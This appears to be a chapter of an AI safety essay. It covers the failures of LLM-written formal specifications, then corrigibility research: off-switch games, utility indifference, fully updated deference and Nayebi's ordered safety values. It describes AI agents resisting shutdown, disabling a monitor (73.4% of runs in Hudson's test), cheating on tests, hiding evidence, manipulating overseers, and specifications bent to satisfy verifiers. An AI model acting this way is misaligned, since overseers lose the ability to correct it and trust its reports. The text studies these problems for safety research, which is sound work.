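The simplest failure is a specification that requires nothing. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java programs that had passed a verifier. Six language models had written all but 749 of them. In 22.7% of the total, the specification placed no condition on the program's result. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. The researchers then tested the specifications against correct results and altered ones. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Most of the models were old by 2026, so current models would probably do better.

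Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, had the highest pass rate, at 94.2% on one benchmark. But in about nine-tenths of its verified specifications that constrained the result, the condition on the input ruled out every valid input. The verifier accepts these specifications because any claim about what happens under an impossible condition is true.

Software can detect some of these empty guarantees. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a formal statement about a mathematical function with contradictory assumptions had passed a comparison of its English translation with the original.

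Specifications can also copy the mistakes of the program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models the written requirements for 1,403 C programs together with the code. The models didn't know that 903 of the programs were wrong. They wrote specifications, and a verifier checked each program against the one written for it:

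| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Share of passes that would be wrong if half of all programs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 33% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5.5 let through 3.7% of wrong programs and only 25.2% of correct ones, so with equal numbers of each, 3.7 of every 28.9 passes, or about 13%, would be wrong. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures, the specification followed the faulty code instead of the requirement, and in the other six it was too weak. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

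Feedback from the verifier is an unreliable remedy because a model can satisfy the verifier by moving the specification closer to the faulty code. In the same study, several rounds of feedback raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5.

Feedback from tests works better. When Misu and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex its specifications' results on one set of tests, the share that were adequate on a separate, hidden set rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. But their measure of adequacy agreed with two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications, so specifications that score well still need to be read.

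### How well the checks work

Many projects use an AI model to judge whether a formal statement matches the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared such a judge with people. On one set of mathematical problems, the judge accepted 97.5% of one translator's statements, while people accepted 62.7%. For a better translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

Running a specification on examples can catch errors that an AI judge misses. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then tested the specifications on both correct and incorrect answers. The best model succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and an AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Some of the most useful tests were "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs, which exposed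 errors that the contests' official tests missed.

Low scores can also result from failed proofs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from late 2025 and earlier scored between 1.2% and 28% on 164 tasks. A specification that accepted a correct answer could still lose credit if the model failed to prove that it did.

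Another approach is to write the specification twice and compare the versions. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,037 specifications that passed both tests and AI judges, each with a logical version and a version that a computer could run. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent exposed errors in 31 problems, or 1.0%. Experts checked 300 of the problems against the original descriptions and found errors in 21. A later proof attempt exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22, or 7.3%. Nine errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions, so a proof that the versions agreed could not have revealed them.

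*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes writing two versions of a specification independently in different formal languages, so that they are less likely to share mistakes. Both versions would still repeat any mistake in the written requirement.

Human review also misses errors. People wrote and reviewed the 50 formal statements of published theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers approved 44 of 46 statements that AI judges had accepted, but a later check in Lean showed that one of the 44 was wrong. By contrast, an expert who audited the AI-written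 textbook statements in *M2F* (2026) found none that needed correction.

Translation can even hide a person's mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system fixed a student's error because the formal statement would not compile otherwise. A similar system might correct a mistake in an engineer's requirement for the battery store, or replace it with another mistake, without the engineer finding out.

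How hard an error is to repair depends strongly on when someone finds it. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalising whole documents, notes that a false alarm from the system's audit leads to one more round of translation. If the audit misses a real mismatch, the system freezes the statement, proves it and builds later proofs on it without checking it again.

Computers can therefore find contradictions, empty guarantees and disagreements between versions, often within hours. Mistakes in what people asked for are harder to find. At Warsaw, even the users discovered the flaw in the landing logic only when they needed to brake.

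### When there is no time to investigate

The accident commission took six months and Fonseca and colleagues took more than eight. A system that acts quickly can do a great deal in that time. If it takes r actions a day, and people need d days to notice an error and f days to fix it, the number of actions it takes under the wrong premise is

r(d + f).

Suppose an error takes 30 days to notice and another 180 to fix. A battery store that starts one charging plan an hour would run about 5,000 plans before the fix, and an AI that acts once a second would take about 18 million actions. If people can pause the system as soon as they notice the error, the time needed to fix it no longer matters, but the AI will already have taken about 2.6 million actions.

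AI can also shorten the investigation. It can try thousands of changes to a program, as the IronFleet test did, or audit a specification overnight. This helps most with errors that a computer can recognise. People still have to decide whether IronFleet ought to guarantee that each request runs only once, and a faster AI will not speed up that decision.

If the first serious error is irreversible, people can't wait for an accident to reveal it. A clean record is surprisingly weak evidence that no such error exists. If n independent trials all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about

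3/n.

The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had made 6,721 flights. If the earlier flights had been independent trials of the same landing logic, they would have ruled out only a failure rate above about one in 2,240. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million successful trials under the conditions the system will face. Landing on one leg on a wet runway with a strong tailwind is rare enough to be missing from a long record of safe landings.

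The distributed systems are a more hopeful precedent because researchers found those bugs by deliberately attacking the systems before relying on them. The same approach could work for an AI whose actions people can test in a laboratory or simulation. It works less well when the danger depends on a combination of conditions that nobody thinks to test, or when the only realistic test is to let the AI act in the world.

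In all these cases, people could also trust the evidence. They may not be able to when an AI benefits from the error, as with a battery planner that charges aged cells gently on inspection days.

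## Agents designed to accept human correction

A battery planner that earns more under a wrong limit has an incentive to hide evidence that the limit is wrong. Some researchers try to remove this incentive by making the agent *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown by its overseers and doesn't try to prevent or manipulate it. One approach leaves the agent unsure of its goal, so that it treats a correction as information about what people want. Another gives the agent a fixed rule to defer to people and lets them change everything else.

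### Learning the goal from people

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward, R(s, a; θ), for action a in state s. Only the human knows θ, which stands for the human's preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities based on what the human does. In the battery store, θ might be how much the operator cares about avoiding cell damage compared with earning revenue.

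Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once without asking, which is worth U to the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot doesn't know U but wants the human to get as much as possible. A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average

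E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a hot charging plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switch off: 0
- wait for an informed operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

This robot does not need to be programmed to obey, because its goal is to give the operator what the operator wants, and being stopped at the right moment serves that goal. The Gödel machine, by contrast, rejected a correction because the correction scored badly by its old goal.

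The result depends on the operator's choice carrying information about U. If the operator stopped the agent at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off.

### Overconfident robots and fallible people

Now suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the plan is worth +10 and knows the operator mistakenly stops one good plan in ten. It expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from waiting and 10 from acting, so it acts. If the plan is really worth −20, the operator would probably have stopped it, but the robot has ruled out that possibility.

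A little doubt would be enough to change its choice. Let the robot assign probability q to +10 and 1 − q to −20, and let the operator make the wrong choice one time in ten in both cases. Then:

- waiting is worth 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 20(1 − q) = 11q − 2
- acting is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20.

Waiting beats acting whenever q is below 18/19, or about 94.7%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

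Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track the value of the action. The second is how much value would be lost by being overruled if overruling were unrelated to the action's value. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want is less useful to them.

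*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes later work in which private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's aims. For example, the battery planner might have a sensor reading that shows the plan is worth +10, while the operator knows only the original odds. On those odds the plan is worth −2 on average, so the operator would stop it, and the planner serves the operator better by not asking.

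Behaviour can also be too ambiguous to reveal a goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose k actions are best for the true goal, m actions (including those k) are best for a rival goal, and a perfectly rational human picks among the best at random. If the robot starts with probability b for the true goal, seeing one such action raises it only to

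bm / [bm + (1 − b)k].

With b = 0.5, k = 1 and m = 2, that is 67%. If k = m, the robot learns nothing. An operator who protects cells for the firefighters' sake and one who does so to save money may make the same choices for years.

### When the right goal is missing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the reward formula contains a mistake. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky option.

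The faulty robot therefore values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human loses on average.

Letting the human recommend shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0. The robot is uncertain about θ, but it can't learn to correct its sign error because every hypothesis it considers contains that error. The guardrail had the same limitation, since none of its hypotheses included ageing.

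Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The human can now ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the states in which the shutdown button works, the faulty version avoids them. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down too, so it does no useful work.

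*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers plan to express dissatisfaction if anything goes wrong. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

### Fully updated deference

Even if the robot starts out unsure, it may not stay unsure. Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with an AI that considers three possible goals and believes people know which is right. If people move to shut it down, it takes this as evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong one. Shutting down then looks sensible, provided the three goals call for very different outcomes and people will pursue the right one reasonably well.

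But the AI can instead keep running, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could. Once it has learned everything that its hypothesis class and the available evidence allow, it no longer has a reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now. If it still can't tell which of several goals is right, it will act on their weighted average, much as if it had a single fixed goal.

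The difference can be small, as in the off-switch example. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, waiting for the operator has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.6. If the robot could discover the plan's true value in some other way that reduced the expected value by c, it would expect 6 − c, and would do better without the operator whenever c is below 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

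This is harmless if the AI ends up with the right goal, but dangerous if its hypothesis class never included that goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It may try hard to learn which colour people prefer, but it can't learn from anything they do that they don't want the paperclips.

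People would then need to change the hypothesis class, or the rule by which the AI learns its goal. Yudkowsky's argument applies here too, because the AI would judge the new learning rule by the goal that the old one leads to. This is the Gödel machine's problem again, with a learning rule in place of a fixed goal. A reply on the Alignment Forum argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against goal uncertainty, though it accepts that the approach may have other problems that can't be solved. The reply is right that uncertainty can still be useful. An AI that is still learning can accept many corrections, and a battery planner may never learn enough to do without its operator. But the protection is weakest with a very capable AI whose designers have left something out, which is the case where people need it most.

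An agent can also become harder to correct without any motive to resist correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "structural incorrigibility" for a learner's loss of the capacity to take in corrections, for instance because earlier self-modifications used it up. It proposes reserving some of that capacity for future corrections.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

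Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown even if its task goal was wrong. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. Until then, it should pursue its normal goal, U_N, with no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it creates should also shut down when the button is pressed.

The obvious method is to reward normal work until someone presses the button and reward shutdown after that, but the two rewards have to match. Suppose the battery planner gets 10 for running and 4 for shutting down, and expects a press with probability 0.5. Preventing the press would raise its expected reward by 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3, so it would sacrifice up to 3 in reward to do so. If it got 15 for shutting down, it would sacrifice up to 2.5 to make the press certain, perhaps by frightening the operator.

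*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the two always match. Let U_S be a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. After first action a, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. After a press, f(a) is a constant that the agent's later choices can't affect, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

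Soares and colleagues found two serious problems. In one, a planner that writes software for 500 charging controllers won't sacrifice any utility to make them respond to the shutdown button, because the compensation in f(a) cancels any loss from controllers that keep running after a shutdown.

The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected utility is calculated *given that nobody presses the button*, so it starts at 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads, and its expected utility rises to 10. The chance of heads is still one half, so the agent now shuts itself down half the time.

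Penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button isn't a satisfactory alternative, because the agent would still gain from finding a form of manipulation that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which Hudson revised in August 2026, proposes a different adjustment. The agent can refuse any update to its goal at no cost. Its new goal then scores each action by what it would achieve under the old goal *if the agent refused updates*, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose the planner expects 10 if it keeps its goal and 8 if it accepts a lower temperature limit, and that blocking the engineers' messages costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

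| Choice | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse the update | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on and accept the update | 8 | 10.1 |
| Block messages, refuse any that arrive | 9 | 9 |
| Block messages, accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |

The planner keeps working and accepts the update. The arm in the coin example would bring no benefit, because the score is calculated as if the agent ignored the button and left the outcome to the coin.

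Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their prompts. The models had to complete coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they were also told how to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time without the new goal and 1.0% of the time with it. Models with the new goal still cheated in 92.2% of attempts, so they were easier to correct but no more honest about the task. Hudson's theory also has some gaps. If an agent can block updates without any sacrifice, doing so isn't strictly worse than allowing them. The method for making new agents corrigible also assumes that designers can list the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

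### Nayebi's ordered values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. truthfulness
4. caution, which penalises irreversible effects
5. the ordinary task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that the task can't outweigh the safety scores. If task scores lie between −B and B, one of the conditions is

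α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Suppose B = 10 and the weights are 2,000 for deference, 1,500 for leaving the off switch working, 1,001 for truthfulness, 1,000 for caution and 1 for the task. Acting without approval lowers the weighted deference score by 2 × 2,000 = 4,000. It can add at most 2,002 + 1,000 + 20 = 3,022 through truthfulness, caution and task value, so the agent waits. It waits even if it is certain that the plan is worth +10 and that the operator often makes mistakes, so deference no longer depends on the agent's doubts. Nayebi proves that in a one-step off-switch game, an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises irreversible effects before it considers the task.

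A further theorem allows for errors in learning and planning, but the guarantee weakens quickly. It bounds the chance of a violation by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the Δs are safety margins between the weights, ε_ctrl measures poor planning and ε_model is the largest error in the weighted total. With the weights above, and a caution score of −0.5 for the mildest irreversible action, the margins are 978, 982 and 480. An error of just 0.01 in the deference score changes the total by 20. Even with perfect planning, the theorem then guarantees only that the chance of a violation is at most 33%.

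The theorem for many steps is more restrictive. It requires every margin to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9, and the guarantee covers only agents that give very little weight to the future. The bound also grows with the number of steps. With γ = 0.1, five steps multiply it by 11,111.

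Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, since an agent can wait for permission and still do harm. The design benefits people if the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they stop the agent whenever the available evidence suggests its action would be worse than shutdown. An operator who wrongly believes that aged cells are safe at 58 °C will approve the dangerous plan, even if the agent defers as designed.

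If attackers alter the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever violate these rules, for much the same reason that no automatic gate can judge every self-modification, but checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests measures engineers could use for each score in current language models, but notes that those for truthfulness and caution work at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a chat, and would need richer data for agents that run for hours. Nayebi is more careful in the 2026 version, which describes the results as no turn-key solution for these models.

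The 2026 version also lowers the caution score if the agent changes its own values or gets people to change them. This discourages the planner from lobbying for a higher temperature limit, but it could also discourage honest reports. Suppose the limit is part of the task goal, and the planner finds evidence that aged cells are unsafe above 50 °C. If it reports this and the engineers immediately lower the limit, its caution score falls. It isn't penalized for staying silent, because the truthfulness score requires only that whatever the agent says be true. By contrast, Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tell its programmers when a safety measure broke.

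### The regress

A guaranteed-safe system's specification could protect amendments directly by ruling out any plan that would take away people's power to change the temperature limit. But a verifier can't apply this rule without a formal definition of that power, and the definition can be wrong too.

Suppose the definition requires that a signed message from the regulator can reach the controller within 24 hours. A plan can satisfy it even if the planner has misled the regulator about the cells. If the government replaces the regulator with a new agency, the definition will still protect the old agency's signature. People could make the definition amendable, but they would need a rule for amending it, and a verifier that protected that rule would need another definition. The hardware proposal's contracts about contracts lead to the same regress.

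Each of the designs above relies on some formal substitute for people's power to correct the agent:

| Design | What represents human correction | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The human's choice to allow or stop an action | The robot has misled the human |
| Utility indifference | An observation that someone has pressed the button | The agent's machines ignore the button |
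| Hudson's transformation | An update sent through a designated channel | The person who knows of the error has no channel |
| Nayebi's values | An "off" reply that leads to shutdown | The operator approves everything |

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting changes to its goals, and finds that the agent gains an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. This incentive is useful against an attacker, but it could also obstruct an engineer trying to fix a mistake in the layer.

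### Is a small fixed rule safer?

One reply is that something has to be unchangeable, and a short rule for amendments is a safer choice than a long specification. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

The arithmetic favours this. Suppose a specification has 1,000 clauses, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error. It almost certainly contains at least one, and if the whole specification is fixed, nobody can repair it. If only a five-clause amendment rule is fixed, the chance of a permanent error is

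1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

But the clauses of an amendment rule may be much harder to get right, because "the people with authority" and "free to decide" are harder to define than "at or below 60 °C". If each of the five clauses has an independent 20% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 67%. That is still better than near certainty, but an error in the amendment rule can block every other repair or give control to the wrong people.

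Designers can keep the rule simple by having it describe a mechanism, such as "stop charging when a valid stop signal arrives". Engineers can then verify the module that implements it without defining freedom or authority. But Carey also wants the agent to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even when the agent's goal is wrong. Verifying the module doesn't show that the agent meets these conditions. In Carey's example, a correctly coded shutdown instruction fails because the robot avoids the states where the instruction applies.

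The small rule therefore works best when the agent has few ways to affect the people and machines that enforce it. If the battery planner can only output charging currents, and the limit is in a file on a separate computer, the verifier may not need a definition of human power. The engineers can change the file, the rule about who may change it, or the computer, so the regress ends with people outside the formal system. A general-purpose agent that can send messages, hire contractors and write software could affect the engineers and the computer, so some part of the system would have to distinguish acceptable effects from unacceptable ones.

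### Reasons to influence an amendment

An external constraint doesn't remove the planner's interest in what the limit will be. Suppose it expects the same revenues as in the Gödel machine example, 10,000 at 60 °C and 8,000 at 50 °C. Anything that makes the amendment 10 percentage points less likely is worth

0.1 × (10,000 − 8,000) = 200

to the planner, which may pursue that gain by choosing which logs the regulator sees.

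A benevolent goal may not prevent this either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. Any chance that people will override it lowers how much of the goal it expects to achieve. If the goal is human welfare, killing or harming everyone would defeat it, but controlling a few overseers would reduce total welfare very little. Suppose seven regulators can veto the plans of an agent that serves a million people. Even if controlling the regulators destroyed their welfare entirely, the total would fall by only 0.0007%, assuming that everyone's welfare counts equally and nobody else suffers. The agent would gain on balance if escaping the veto raised total welfare by more than that. To deter an agent that could gain 5% this way, about 5% of the population would have to hold the veto.

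The figures depend on Clark's assumptions, and Clark accepts that how often real systems have settled goals of this kind is an open question. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to preserve their judgement, as in the off-switch game. But uncertainty about the goal can also tempt an agent to steer what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses how agents that learn their values as they go may have a reason to do this because of the values they already hold. A planner that has to satisfy the operator's stated preferences might persuade the operator to state ones that are easier to satisfy.

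Designers can weaken these incentives. If the planner's goal covers only today's revenue and amendments take effect tomorrow, the planner gains nothing by opposing them. This won't work if training selects planners by a year's revenue, since planners that happen to delay amendments will score better. Hudson's transformation would remove the planner's reason to resist updates to its own goal. But the temperature limit is outside the planner, so designers would have to treat a change in the limit as an update too.

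They could also forbid manipulation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer. It is hard to judge which influence is inappropriate, because the engineers need the planner to influence them when it has found a real fault. A true report about overheated cells and a misleading one about the cost of a lower limit may both change their minds. This judgement matters less if the engineers have their own thermometers and someone other than the planner chooses which cells they test.
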